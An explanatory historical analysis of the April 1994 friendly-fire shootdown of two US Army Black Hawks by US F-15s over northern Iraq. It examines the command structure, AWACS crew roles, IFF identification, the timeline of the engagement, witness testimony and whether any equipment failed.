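# The 1994 Black Hawk friendly-fire shootdown over northern Iraq: an accident of miscoordination and what it means for testing command systems

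## Who was flying over northern Iraq in April 1994, and who controlled them?

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters and the helicopters belonged to the same operation, and the crew of one radar aircraft was responsible for controlling both. The sky was clear, and nearly all the equipment appears to have worked. People who study accidents still argue about the case, partly because no equipment failure obviously caused it.

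GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) is the source of much of the public record on who was in the air, who could give orders to whom, and how one crew could tell that another aircraft was friendly. GAO, the General Accounting Office, audited the US government for Congress. Its investigators interviewed more than 160 people and went through thousands of documents, but the Department of Defense refused to let them question the officers who had run the disciplinary proceedings.

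### The operation and its two zones

Operation Provide Comfort began in April 1991, after a revolt against the Iraqi government had failed and Kurds and other people of the north had fled the advancing Iraqi army. In Resolution 688, the United Nations Security Council demanded that Iraq stop repressing the Kurds and called on member states to help meet the region's humanitarian needs. The United States and twelve other countries sent military units, which brought emergency aid and prepared transit camps inside Iraq so that the refugees could return.

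To protect the Kurds, the coalition set up two zones, one inside the other. The larger was a no-fly zone, which closed all Iraqi airspace north of the 36th parallel to Iraqi aircraft. American, British, French and Turkish aircraft patrolled this zone, which the military documents call the tactical area of responsibility (TAOR). The smaller was a security zone that no Iraqi forces could enter.

The coalition's forward ground post was at Zakhu, a town inside the security zone near the Turkish border. The Military Coordination Center there kept a direct link with the Iraqi military, the relief agencies and the Kurdish leaders. Zakhu is in the northwest, so an aircraft flying from there to the city of Irbil heads east and south, out of the security zone and deep into the no-fly zone. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, an otherwise very useful paper by Leveson, Allen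 and Storey, places the town in the northeast corner of the security zone, but GAO reports that the helicopters flew east from Zakhu on the day of the shootdown.

By then the operation had run for three years. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later counted more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours of flying without a major accident.

### Three groups of aircraft

Planners called a day's flying a "mission package". A typical package had 30 to 40 fighters, plus aircraft for special jobs, and they took off in a fixed order.

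The AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) is a large radar aircraft whose crew tracks, identifies and directs other aircraft. It took off about two hours before the other fixed-wing aircraft and orbited in Turkish airspace, slightly north of the no-fly zone.

The F-15s came next. Their pilots had to search the zone with radar and electronic sensors before anyone else went in, which the military called "sanitizing" the area. Once they were satisfied that it held no hostile aircraft, they stayed in orbit as air cover for the rest of the package. The F-15 pilots therefore entered the zone to look for enemy aircraft and expected no friendly ones to be there.

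The Black Hawks did not fit this timetable. They belonged to an Army detachment at Diyarbakir in Turkey that supported the Military Coordination Center. Their crews flew supplies and the center's liaison staff to Zakhu, then flew further in to visit Kurdish villages, check conditions in the security zone and keep up a visible presence. They also flew search and rescue. These flights depended on what came up that day. Because the helicopters went to Zakhu so often, the operation had granted them an official exception to the rule that fighters enter first. According to Leveson and colleagues, nobody had told the fighter pilots about this exception.

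Nearly everyone who flew was on temporary duty. The AWACS crews trained at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma and deployed for rotations of roughly 30 days. The two F-15 pilots belonged to a squadron at Spangdahlem in Germany. Newcomers had to learn the operation's rules quickly from written orders, briefings and whoever already knew them.

### The chain of command

Authority over the American units ran from the US Commander in Chief, Europe, to the commander of a Combined Task Force at Incirlik Air Base in Turkey. (Formally the task force had two heads, one American and one Turkish.) The task force commander had operational control of the US Army and Air Force units, which meant he could assign their tasks and set their objectives. He had only tactical control of the British, French and Turkish units, which covered the detailed, usually local, direction of movements needed to carry out a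 mission. Their own commands kept all other authority over them.

Below him the chain of command split in two. One branch was the Combined Forces Air Component, which had operational control of the fighters and the AWACS. Its commander worked through a Director of Operations, who seems to have had more authority than his title suggests. The air commander also led two wings, and the task force commander told GAO that the director was acting as air commander. The director ran each day's flying through the Mission Director, on the ground at Incirlik, and the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS. A lieutenant colonel and three majors took turns in these two posts.

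On the Army's side the commander of the Military Coordination Center ran the Black Hawk operations.

On paper, the two sides met below the task force commander, because the air component had tactical control of the Army helicopters. Leveson and colleagues contradict themselves on this, at one point giving the air component operational control of every aircraft in the zone, so GAO's account is safer to rely on. Tactical control let the air component direct a Black Hawk's movements but gave it no authority over the helicopter's mission.

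Tactical control of the helicopters depended on knowing where they would be, but the Army center gave the air component little of that information. Leveson and colleagues report that the center sent a weekly helicopter schedule that was too incomplete to plan with. The center also wrote daily situation reports, but these lacked detailed flight information and came too late for the next day's flying list, and nobody had set up a procedure for passing them to the air component. The task force had once had an officer in charge of coordinating the two organizations, but it abolished the post in a reorganization after the mission changed in September 1991 and created no other channel in its place. Leveson and colleagues conclude that the helicopters and the fixed-wing aircraft had separate control structures that joined only at the task force commander. That seems right as an account of how the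 operation ran, even if the formal arrangements contained one more link.

### Who did what aboard the AWACS

The AWACS crew had four jobs. They controlled aircraft on the way to and from the no-fly zone, coordinated refueling in the air, gave warning of threats and directed aircraft inside the zone, and detected and identified unknown aircraft. GAO sets out how they divided the work:

| Position | Responsibility |
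|---|---|
| Mission Crew Commander | The AWACS mission as a whole; direct supervision of the Senior Director, the Air Surveillance Officer and the technicians for radar, communications and data |
| Senior Director | Supervising and directing the controllers |
| Enroute controller | The operation's aircraft on the way to and from the no-fly zone |
| No-fly-zone controller | The operation's aircraft inside the zone |
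| Tanker controller | Refueling in the air |
| Air Surveillance Officer | Supervising the technicians who identified and monitored aircraft from outside the operation |
| Airborne Command Element | Acting for the air component's Director of Operations; reporting to the Mission Director on the ground |

A Turkish controller also flew on every mission. When a new AWACS crew made its first flight in Turkey, experienced staff or instructors went along to answer questions about local procedure.

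This division depends on whose aircraft each one is, which the crew may not yet know. An unidentified radar contact could be a friendly aircraft, which the controllers handle, or one that isn't friendly, which surveillance handles. Air Force regulations required surveillance to track unknown contacts throughout the no-fly zone. After the shootdown, however, the surveillance staff said that they were responsible for the area south of the 36th parallel and that the controllers handled everything north of it. The controllers said that surveillance was responsible for unknown aircraft everywhere. Leveson and colleagues, who report the disagreement, point out that these statements were made under threat of court-martial, so it is hard to tell what each person had believed beforehand.

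The enroute controller and the no-fly-zone controller divided responsibility by geography. When an aircraft entered the no-fly zone, the enroute controller was supposed to hand it over to the no-fly-zone controller. But the crews had no written guidance on controlling helicopters inside the zone, and they had fallen into the habit of leaving the Black Hawks with the enroute controller.

The Airborne Command Element, code-named "Duke", was outside this hierarchy. He flew on the AWACS as the "eyes and ears" of the Director of Operations but was not one of its controllers. In a war such as Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, a colonel or a general held the post and managed the air battle. In Provide Comfort, a major or a lieutenant colonel held it and mostly reacted to events, but he could still stop fighters from engaging a hostile or unknown aircraft. The Air Force's accident board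 cited testimony that he had no decision-making authority. GAO judged that testimony inaccurate, and the evidence supports GAO. The standing orders of December 1993 made his direction final, and about a week before the shootdown another officer in the post had called F-15s off an Iraqi aircraft. Both the Director of Operations and the task force commander backed him.

### The written rules

Crews worked from two main documents. One was the Air Tasking Order, the daily list of flights with their times and identification codes. For most aircraft, pilots could use it to see who would be where and when. For the Black Hawks, planners wrote "as required" instead of flying times because nobody could fix the helicopters' schedule far enough ahead. An F-15 pilot could tell from the list that Black Hawks might fly, but not whether any would be in the zone when he arrived.

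The Airspace Control Order was the standing rulebook. The Director of Operations published it in two volumes, and every aircrew had to read both. It required fighters to search the zone first. It also required a crew that met an "unusual circumstance" to report it as soon as possible to the Airborne Command Element, or to the AWACS crew if he was unavailable, though the first volume let crews report to either. The second volume listed six such circumstances, including any intercept of an unidentified aircraft. Operation officials told GAO that they had designed the order to slow a possible engagement so that the air component would have time to check.

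The rules of engagement set out what pilots had to do before firing. The operation's commander based them on guidelines from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and made them deliberately cautious, because aircraft of several nations shared the sky and friendly fire had been common in Desert Storm. Pilots had to allow for the possibility that an aircraft was hard to identify, was flown by a defector who was owed safe conduct, or was in distress with a crew that was lost. According to Leveson and colleagues, the rules gave the Airborne Command Element responsibility for the engagement of unidentified aircraft, although some pilots thought the decision was theirs when a threat was imminent.

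### How one aircraft recognized another

A pilot cannot see another aircraft's markings at long range, and radar can detect the aircraft but not show whose it is. Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps identify it through a coded radio exchange. An interrogator on the challenging aircraft transmits a signal, and a transponder on the other aircraft sends back a coded reply. The challenger's equipment checks the reply and, if it is valid, displays a symbol to the pilot.

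The questions come in several kinds, called modes, and they differ in how much an answer proves:

- Mode I is a general identification signal with only 32 possible codes. Many aircraft share the same one, so a correct reply marks the sender as a member of a group.
- Mode II has 4,096 possible codes and identifies a particular aircraft. Anyone who has the day's Air Tasking Order can compare the reply with the code listed there.
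- Mode IV is encrypted. Both aircraft must carry compatible codes in their cryptographic equipment, and a valid reply therefore identifies a friend with high confidence.

Under the Airspace Control Order, Modes II and IV were the primary means of identifying friendly aircraft inside the zone. Mode III, which civilian aircraft also use, was not used there. The Black Hawks' transponders could answer in Modes I, II and IV, and the F-15s could interrogate in all three. The AWACS also received IFF replies, which gave its crew a second, separate view of the same aircraft.

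IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but not that it is hostile. An aircraft that does not reply may be hostile, or it may be a friendly one with a faulty transponder, the wrong code, or a mountain blocking the signal. The interrogator's settings also matter. On some settings, an F-15 would display any Mode I or II reply, whatever its code. On a setting that looks for one particular code, a friendly aircraft that replies with a different code is no easier to recognize than one that does not reply.

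This matters most for Mode I, because the operation used two Mode I codes at once. On 14 April the code was 42 outside the no-fly zone and 52 inside it. The operation also used one radio frequency for aircraft en route and another for aircraft in the zone. A crew crossing from Turkey into Iraq was therefore supposed to change both settings at the border. But other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept the outside code and that nobody had ever told them it was wrong.

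## What happened on 14 April 1994?

Stars and Stripes (1994), the newspaper of the US forces, published the most detailed public timeline of the day, an almost minute-by-minute account based on the report of the Air Force's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board. Its times are one hour later than those in some other accounts, which put the first missile launch at 10:30 instead of 11:30. The intervals between events match, so one set of times is probably Iraqi and the other Turkish.

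Some of this timeline comes from recordings. The Board replayed the AWACS's tapes of what its radar and IFF receivers picked up, and it also had tapes of radio traffic. But the lead F-15 pilot forgot to switch on the recorder for his head-up display, the glass panel that shows a pilot flight and target data, and he never made the required call telling his wingman to switch on his. As Leveson and colleagues point out, this means the pilots' accounts are the only evidence for some of what they did and saw.

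The witnesses testified under threat of prosecution. On the day of the shootdown, the Air Force had begun a safety investigation, which promises witnesses confidentiality. That investigation stopped after the Secretary of Defense ordered an accident investigation, whose evidence the military can use in disciplinary cases.

### The helicopters go in first

The two Black Hawks, Eagle 1 and Eagle 2, left Diyarbakir for Zakhu at 9:22. At 10:16 the AWACS crew set the Senior Director's display to show an "H" whenever the AWACS received the helicopters' IFF replies. The helicopters entered the no-fly zone at about 10:21, reported to the enroute controller and landed at Zakhu a few minutes later. They kept the Mode I code and radio frequency meant for use outside the zone. The AWACS crew could still track them, and no one on the AWACS told them to change either setting. Another pilot from the helicopters'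 unit testified that he assumed the AWACS crew would tell him if they wanted him to change frequency.

The helicopters picked up their passengers at Zakhu and now carried 26 people: 15 Americans, three Turks, two Britons, one Frenchman and five civilians from northern Iraq. They included the American colonel who commanded the Military Coordination Center, the officer about to replace him, and the center's Turkish co-commander.

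At 10:54 the crews radioed that they were leaving "Whiskey" for "Lima", the code words for Zakhu and Irbil. According to Stars and Stripes, the AWACS crew did not know what "Lima" meant and did not look it up. Leveson and colleagues write that the crews reported they were on their way to Irbil. The crews did mean that, but the controllers apparently did not understand it. The AWACS crew did know, as GAO established, that the helicopters had left Zakhu and were heading east into the zone, but they didn't know how far the helicopters were going. This mattered because a helicopter flying to a nearby village would soon land, while one bound for Irbil would still be in the air when the fighters came.

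At 11:12 the helicopters entered the mountains, flying low down a valley. Their radar returns and IFF replies faded from the AWACS displays, and the "H" disappeared from the Senior Director's screen. An air surveillance officer noticed and sent an electronic arrow to the Senior Director's screen to point out the loss. The Senior Director took no action, and the arrow disappeared after a minute. Leveson and colleagues place the loss of contact just after the F-15s entered the zone, but the Board places it eight minutes earlier.

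### The fighters arrive

The F-15s had taken off from Incirlik at 10:35. The lead pilot was in charge of the flight and the wingman supported him, although the wingman commanded their squadron. Their morning briefing had covered the movements of Iraqi aircraft, mobile missile sites and the political situation in Rwanda, but nobody had mentioned that Black Hawks would be in the zone.

The fighter pilots then checked in with the AWACS controllers at 11:05 and the Airborne Command Element at 11:15, both of whom could have told them about the helicopters. The lead pilot asked the Airborne Command Element whether he had any information to pass on, and he said no. At 11:20, about an hour after the helicopters, the fighters entered the zone and changed to the code and frequency used inside it. The helicopters were still on the outside frequency, so their crews apparently heard none of the radio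 calls that followed.

Several people who could have told the F-15 pilots about the Black Hawks did not mention them, and the pilots, who expected to be the first aircraft in the zone, had no reason to ask about the helicopters by name. The timeline does not support the stronger claim by Leveson and colleagues that almost everyone involved had repeatedly told the pilots there were no friendly helicopters in the zone.

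The no-fly-zone controller was now responsible for the fighters. This was the AWACS crew's first mission in the theater, and the instructor who was supposed to help him had gone to the back of the aircraft at about 11:00 to nap. The controller was listening to both frequencies and had seen the helicopters on his display before they faded. At 11:21, thinking they had landed again, he asked the Senior Director whether he could remove their symbols, and the Senior Director agreed.

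### Two radio calls

By 11:22 the lead pilot had a radar contact 40 nautical miles away. It was moving at about 130 knots (150 miles an hour) close to the ground, 52 nautical miles north of the zone's southern boundary. According to the Board, it was heading almost due east, but air component officials later told GAO the helicopters were flying southeast. The pilot tried IFF and got no lasting reply. He reported the contact and its position to the AWACS.

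The no-fly-zone controller answered "clear there", meaning that he had nothing on radar at that location. His display did show nothing there, but he knew that two friendly helicopters had been flying in the zone a few minutes earlier, and he didn't mention them.

Almost immediately, at 11:23, the helicopters' IFF replies began to reappear intermittently on the display, close to the position the lead pilot had reported. The "H" also returned to the Senior Director's screen, but nobody told the fighter pilots.

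At 11:25 the lead pilot called again, now 20 nautical miles from the target, and the wingman said he had it on his equipment too. This time the controller answered "hits there". A "hit" is a radar return, and a "paint" is an IFF reply. A controller who had noticed an IFF reply should have answered "paints there". According to Stars and Stripes, replays of the AWACS tapes clearly show paints at the position the pilot gave. The lead pilot therefore learned that the AWACS had a radar return where he did, but not that the aircraft was sending friendly IFF replies.

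Leveson and colleagues attribute the second answer to the enroute controller. The Board attributes it to the no-fly-zone controller, which is more plausible because the fighters had already switched to his frequency.

According to GAO's account of the last seven minutes, the helicopters' IFF replies were intermittent but increasingly frequent for about three minutes, then continuous for the next two. In the final two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were so close together on the AWACS displays that the crew could no longer tell them apart. So the crew had roughly five minutes, from 11:23 to 11:28, when they could have seen that the F-15s were closing on friendly aircraft.

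It's harder to know what the no-fly-zone controller noticed. His word "hits" suggests that he had missed the IFF replies, since he had no reason to withhold them. But the tapes show what was available on the displays, not what anyone was looking at.

### One pass each

The pilots still had to identify the aircraft by eye. The lead pilot told GAO that he stayed high for as long as he could and dropped down only briefly because he was worried about ground fire, flying into terrain and a possible threat from other aircraft.

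At 11:28 he flew past the helicopters once, at about 450 knots (518 miles an hour). At the closest point he was 1,000 feet to the side of them and 500 feet above, or about 1,100 feet away. He estimated that he looked at them for 3 to 4 seconds. At about 760 feet a second, that gave him roughly half a mile of flying in which to decide what he was seeing. He was also below the ridge line, in a narrow valley that grew narrower ahead of him.

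The wingman also made one pass, about 1,500 feet above the helicopters, and estimated that he looked at them for 2 to 3 seconds. He told GAO that in hindsight "we should have taken another pass", though he had been comfortable with the decision at the time. Both pilots gave their estimates well after the event, but neither had an obvious motive to understate how long he looked.

The Board commissioned a filmed re-creation in which an F-15 approached a Black Hawk from various heights, distances and directions. The Board concluded that the pilots probably could not have made out the helicopters' markings at the speeds, heights and distances of the two passes.

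The lead pilot decided that the helicopters were Hinds, the NATO name for the Mi-24, a Russian-built attack helicopter that Iraq flew. He told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and that the helicopters were not behaving in a hostile way. He assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, but he acknowledged that Syria and Iran had Hinds too. According to Leveson and colleagues, he also took out a book of aircraft pictures and compared the silhouettes. He would have had little time to do that in a look of 3 or 4 seconds, and because there is no recording, his own statement is the only evidence that he did.

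### "Tally two"

The lead pilot radioed "tally two Hinds", where "tally" means that the pilot can see the target. The no-fly-zone controller answered "copy Hinds", which only acknowledged the call. He then asked the Senior Director whether he was listening, and the Senior Director said yes. The Board found no indication that the senior people on the AWACS made any radio calls during the intercept or gave any guidance to the pilots or their own crew.

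The lead pilot also asked his wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman called "tally two". According to Leveson and colleagues, the lead pilot took this as confirmation that the helicopters were Hinds, but the wingman later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

The literal words fit the wingman's reading, since the lead pilot had named a type of helicopter and the wingman's reply left it out. But the circumstances support the lead pilot's reading. He had asked for confirmation, and a reply that raises no doubt usually sounds like agreement, perhaps more so when it comes from the listener's squadron commander. Leveson and colleagues also describe a policy of minimizing radio talk, which led to clipped phrases and made people reluctant to clear up possible misunderstandings.

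Either man could have cleared this up in a few seconds. The lead pilot could have asked what the wingman meant, but the wingman had more reason to speak, because only he knew that he hadn't identified the helicopters. On either reading, the identification depended entirely on one pilot's look of 3 or 4 seconds.

### The missiles

The fighters climbed and circled to come in from behind. At 11:29 the lead pilot reported that he was engaging and told his wingman to "arm hot", or ready his missiles. The lead pilot would take the rear helicopter and the wingman the front one. By his own account, the lead pilot tried Mode I one last time and again got no reply.

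At 11:30 he fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile, from about 4 nautical miles. It hit the rear helicopter seven seconds later. The helicopter caught fire, began to break apart and burst into flames when it hit the ground. It had been flying steadily between 120 and 200 feet above the ground, which suggests that its crew either had not seen the fighters or had not considered them a threat.

Kurdish witnesses saw the front helicopter swerve left and right, then bank steeply into a narrow valley. About 20 seconds after the first shot, the wingman fired a heat-seeking AIM-9 Sidewinder from about 1.5 nautical miles, and the helicopter exploded.

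Eight minutes had passed since the lead pilot's first call about an unknown aircraft, and two since his pass. When he made that first call, the helicopters would have needed 24 minutes to reach the 36th parallel, even if they had turned and flown straight south at 130 knots. The Mission Director told GAO that the fighters had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and come back before the helicopters could have left the zone.

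At 11:31 the F-15s made two passes over the wreckage, and the wingman radioed that nobody could have survived. An hour later the Mission Director called the AWACS to say that two Black Hawks were unaccounted for.

### Who knew what

In the table, (T) marks a state of mind for which the main evidence is the person's own testimony, given under threat of prosecution.

| Time and event | F-15 pilots | Enroute controller | No-fly-zone controller | Airborne Command Element | Helicopter crews |
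|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:54: helicopters leave Zakhu | Flying from Incirlik; did not know that Black Hawks were in the zone | Knew they had left and were heading east, but not their destination | Could see them on his display | Had their symbols on his display | Knew their route and had reported it in code |
| 11:12: helicopters fade from radar | Knew nothing of them, and heard nothing about them at the 11:15 check-in | Lost radar and IFF contact | Lost contact; by 11:21 thought they had landed | Did not mention them at 11:15 | In mountains, where radio contact was often limited |
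| 11:22: first call | Had an unknown contact; heard that the AWACS had nothing there | Had no contact on his display | Had no contact on his display | Was aware of the intercept as it developed | Apparently heard none of the calls |
| 11:25: second call | Knew the AWACS now had a radar return; still had no identification | Could have seen friendly IFF replies; what he noticed is unclear | Reported the radar return only, with IFF replies also on his display | Was aware of the intercept | Apparently heard none of the calls |
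| 11:28: visual passes | Lead pilot believed he saw Hinds (T); wingman saw two helicopters of uncertain type (T) | Could have heard the identification only if he was listening to the fighters' frequency | Heard "Hinds" and acknowledged it | Heard the identification; suspected an Iraqi trap (T) | May have seen the fighters; nobody survived to say |
| 11:29 to 11:30: engagement | Lead pilot thought his wingman had confirmed (T); wingman knew that he had not (T) | Gave no warning | Gave no warning | Did not expect the pilots to fire so soon (T) | Rear crew flew on steadily; front crew tried to escape |

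Some of the testimony deserves more trust than the rest. The lead pilot's radio call supports his claim that he believed the helicopters were Hinds, because he made the call before anyone had reason to think about a trial. The wingman is unlikely to have invented his statement that he never identified the helicopters, because it made him look worse and the Board faulted him for not telling the lead pilot.

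The lead pilot is a less reliable witness on the IFF replies. On the day of the shootdown, he said his first check had produced a positive Mode IV response, the encrypted reply that identifies a friendly aircraft. Nine days later, he told the Board the response had lasted only a second and attributed it to an "anomaly" in his equipment. Both statements can be true, but the second makes his decision to continue easier to defend.

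The Airborne Command Element's testimony is the hardest to judge. He told the Board that when he heard the visual identification, he started working out a plan in case the helicopters were bait in an Iraqi trap. He said he did not step in because he thought the pilots had not yet committed to anything, and he expected them at least to state their intentions or ask for guidance first. The first missile was fired two minutes after the pass, so it is believable that the attack surprised him, but this doesn't explain why he stayed silent after the lead pilot announced at 11:29 that he was engaging. He also had a strong interest in how his silence was explained, since the Air Force later brought charges against him.

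## Did any of the equipment fail?

According to Leveson and colleagues, "All the physical components worked exactly as intended, except perhaps for the IFF system." That exception is important because F-15 pilots relied on IFF to recognize friendly aircraft before they could see them. If it had shown a steady friendly reply on 14 April, the pilots would almost certainly not have fired.

Engineers say a component has failed when it does not do what its specification requires. A display that misleads its user or an unsuitable radio has not failed in this sense if it meets its specification.

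Some of the equipment clearly worked. The lead F-15's radar detected two low, slow helicopters at 40 nautical miles, both missiles hit, and the AWACS recorded the helicopters' signals well enough for the Board to replay them. It is less clear whether the IFF equipment, the radios, and the AWACS's displays and consoles worked properly.

### The wrong-code explanation

The Board President, the Air Force general who led the accident investigation, concluded that the fighters received no Mode I IFF reply because the helicopters were still using the code for outside the no-fly zone. GAO reprinted his written opinion.

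Later in 1994, an Air Force task force compared the Board President's conclusion with the pilots' testimony about how they had set their interrogators. On several attempts, the settings they described should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever its code. GAO agreed with the task force and called the conclusion erroneous. The helicopters were also sending the correct Mode II codes, as listed in that day's Air Tasking Order. With the settings described, the lead pilot should therefore have seen both Mode I and Mode II replies.

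The lead pilot described four interrogations in his 23 April testimony. The Board's report included three of them, one of which used a setting that should have shown any code. The one it left out used the same setting and is the hardest to explain, because the pilot was closer to the helicopters than on his first attempt at that setting and the AWACS was receiving their Mode I and II replies more and more often.

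The Board President told GAO that the report listed only the interrogation attempts the Board was certain about. The lead pilot's statement on the day differed from his later testimony, which made it hard to tell how many times he had interrogated the helicopters. This caution was reasonable, but it meant the report omitted the evidence that least fitted the wrong-code explanation.

The wrong code might still explain some of the missing replies. If the lead pilot was looking for code 52 on his other attempts, his display would not have shown a reply with code 42. But the code can't explain the attempts on which his display should have shown replies with any code, unless he misremembered his settings. His testimony is the main evidence for those settings, because there is no recording from his cockpit.

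The Airspace Control Order gave priority to Modes II and IV, but the lead pilot's briefing that morning specified Modes I and IV. He therefore planned to use Mode I, the only mode in which the helicopters had the wrong code, instead of Mode II, in which their codes were right.

Leveson and colleagues report the task force's finding as if it concerned Mode IV. GAO's account limits the finding to Modes I and II. It could hardly apply to Mode IV, which depends on compatible codes, so the missing Mode IV replies need a separate explanation.

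### The one-second reply

The lead pilot first reported a positive Mode IV reply, then described it as a one-second anomaly in his equipment. According to Leveson and colleagues, the display showed no Mode IV reply from the target for the remaining four or five seconds of the interrogation. The Board President accepted that there was a momentary friendly response. He also recorded that the lead pilot tried Mode IV twice more and the wingman tried once, all without a reply.

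If the one-second reply was genuine, at least one helicopter had a compatible code and a transponder that could answer in Mode IV, and the lead F-15 could receive and display the answer. If the lead pilot was right that it was an anomaly, his equipment briefly showed a friendly reply that no helicopter had sent. That would be a malfunction, even though the helicopters were in fact friendly.

The Board President wrote that he could not establish why the Mode IV attempts had failed. He offered five possible reasons and thought that one or more of them probably applied.

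He first suggested that both pilots might have selected the wrong interrogation mode. This would require both to make the same mistake, and the momentary reply the lead pilot received, if genuine, suggests that he had selected the right mode at least once. He could still have selected the wrong mode in later attempts, when he was also flying the intercept and talking on the radio.

Another possibility was that both F-15s' interrogators had processed the helicopters' signals incorrectly. The tests described below give some reason to doubt the wingman's interrogator but none to doubt the lead pilot's.

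The Board President also suggested that the codes in both helicopters' transponders might have been loaded incorrectly. The commander of the US Army in Europe objected that nothing in the Board's report supported this, and the US Commander in Chief, Europe, agreed. The Board President's wording stayed in the report unchanged, with the objection attached. A genuine one-second reply would also be evidence against a loading error, at least in the helicopter that sent it.

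The fourth suggestion was "garbling". Two helicopters flying close together with the same code can reply at almost the same moment, and their replies can overlap so that the receiver cannot read either. The AWACS was receiving readable Mode I and II replies from the same pair, so overlap did not ruin every reply. But this is fairly weak evidence against garbling, because the AWACS was in a different place and the replies were in different modes.

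Finally, mountains might have blocked the signal from time to time. This fits a reply that lasted one second, since the helicopters were flying low along a valley and the AWACS was also receiving them only intermittently at first. It fits the later attempts less well. Radar needs a clear line to its target too, and both fighters had the helicopters on their equipment at 20 nautical miles. The lead pilot made his last Mode I check shortly before he fired a radar-guided missile from about 4 nautical miles, when a ridge is unlikely to have been in the way. (A code mismatch could explain that last failure, depending on his settings.)

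Terrain therefore seems the most likely reason for the first failures, but no single reason explains all of them well. GAO also could not determine why the fighters got no Mode IV response.

Whether any IFF equipment failed depends on which of these explanations is correct. A faulty interrogator would be a component failure. But if garbling or terrain kept the replies from reaching the pilots, all the IFF equipment may have met its specifications.

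### What the tests could and could not show

The Board checked for a fault in several ways, including taking testimony from the two pilots and from those who had flown the same F-15s immediately before and after the shootdown. All said they had had no trouble with the IFF equipment and had successfully interrogated other aircraft in Modes I and IV. This makes a lasting fault less likely, although they could all have missed an intermittent one.

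A few days after the shootdown, the Board commissioned tests of both fighters' equipment. The tests revealed nothing that would have stopped the lead aircraft from interrogating and displaying Modes I, II and IV. The wingman's interrogator could send interrogations in all three modes and display replies in Modes I and II, but it could not display the Mode IV signals that the test set generated. This is the only direct evidence of a fault in the fighters' IFF equipment, and Mode IV is the only mode in which the Board President recorded an interrogation attempt by the wingman.

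The Board then removed the interrogators and sent them to two Air Force laboratories, which took them apart. The laboratories tested the equipment without recalibrating it, so recalibration could not have hidden a fault. They found no problem that would have affected performance.

These results don't strictly contradict each other. The first test used the equipment as installed in the aircraft, while the laboratories examined components after the Board had removed them. A fault in a part that stayed in the aircraft, or in the test set, could explain both results, but GAO reports no such finding. Even if the wingman's interrogator was faulty, that would explain only the wingman's failed attempt, because the lead pilot made the other attempts with equipment that passed.

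The crash destroyed one of the helicopters' transponders and partly destroyed the other. A Department of Defense laboratory concluded that the partly destroyed one had been switched on, but could not tell whether it had been fully working.

The AWACS tapes are better evidence than the wreckage. They recorded replies from the helicopters in Modes I and II during the intercept, so at least one transponder was working in those two modes. The F-15 pilots said they received no replies in those same minutes.

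No comparable evidence exists for Mode IV. Within days of the shootdown, the operation began to require spoken confirmation of a positive Mode IV check before any of its aircraft entered the zone. If the helicopter crews had done such a check on the morning of 14 April, investigators would have known whether the helicopters' Mode IV equipment was working about an hour before the F-15s arrived.

### Radios that could not talk to each other

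The radios are a clearer case, because no one has suggested that any of them was broken. The F-15s carried HAVE QUICK II, a radio system that resists jamming by changing frequency many times a second. Two aircrews can talk over it only if their radios are compatible and synchronized.

Leveson and colleagues write that the Army helicopters did not have this technology, but one of the two had HAVE QUICK II, and the other had an older version that was incompatible with the fighters' radios. Some of the Army's other helicopters also lacked HAVE QUICK II, and the air component declined to supply the cryptographic support that the Army crews needed to synchronize with everyone else.

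The F-15s' radios also had an ordinary mode that any of these aircraft could receive. The Airspace Control Order required fighter pilots to use this mode with certain types of aircraft that lacked HAVE QUICK. As Leveson and colleagues point out, the list of those types left out the Black Hawk.

The helicopter crews could not hear the fighters for two reasons. They were on a different frequency, and their radios could not follow the fighters' transmissions in HAVE QUICK mode. Even on the zone's frequency, they could not have followed the conversation unless the fighter pilots had also left HAVE QUICK mode. The Board President's opinion mentions only the frequency, which makes it look as if the helicopter crews could have solved the problem by changing it.

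The task force commander testified that people had told him the helicopters used the enroute frequency as a safety measure because they lacked HAVE QUICK. This made some sense, since the crews could at least talk to the AWACS on that frequency. But it protected them from the fighters only if the AWACS crew passed the information on or the fighter pilots changed radio mode, which their rules did not require them to do for Black Hawks.

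Leveson and colleagues cite testimony that in October 1993, six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radar onto the Black Hawks too often. The pilots said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fixed-wing aircraft, but they got new radios only after the shootdown.

A shared radio channel might well have prevented the attack. If a helicopter crew had heard a fighter pilot describe an unknown aircraft at the crew's own position, it would have had up to eight minutes to speak up.

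The helicopters also carried satellite radios for reaching their own headquarters from the mountains, but the crews had to land to use them.

### What the AWACS displays left out

The "H" on the Senior Director's screen disappeared whenever the helicopters' IFF replies did. The AWACS displays also carried a track symbol labeled "EE01", for Eagle Flight. When the helicopters' signals faded at 11:12, the computer kept moving this symbol at their last known speed and direction.

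For the next nine minutes, the moving symbol showed an estimated position. At 130 knots, the speed the lead pilot's radar later measured for the helicopters, the symbol would have moved almost 20 nautical miles in that time. The helicopters were following a valley, so they could have been some distance from the symbol.

The "H" had another weakness. The crew had set it to respond to Mode I code 42, the code for use outside the no-fly zone. This was reasonable at 10:16, when the helicopters were still outside. But under the rules they should have changed to code 52 at the border, and if they had, the "H" would presumably have disappeared when they entered the zone. It worked inside the zone only because the helicopter crews were using the wrong code. (Snook's explanation of the shootdown deals with why they did so.)

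The attention arrow that the air surveillance officer sent to the Senior Director also worked as its designers apparently intended. An alert light on the Senior Director's console blinked with it, and the system removed both after 60 seconds, although he hadn't acknowledged either. The time limit presumably keeps old alerts from cluttering the screen, but here it also removed a question that nobody had answered. The surveillance officer then adjusted the radar to detect slower objects.

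At his court-martial, the Senior Director gave two reasons for letting the crew remove the track symbol at 11:21. First, the symbol no longer had an active signal behind it, so the crew assumed that the helicopters had landed. Second, a data link was sending the AWACS picture to commanders on the ground in real time, and the crew worried about showing them something false. He considered suspending the symbol instead, but said that this would also have been inaccurate, because the crew did not know where or when the helicopters had landed.

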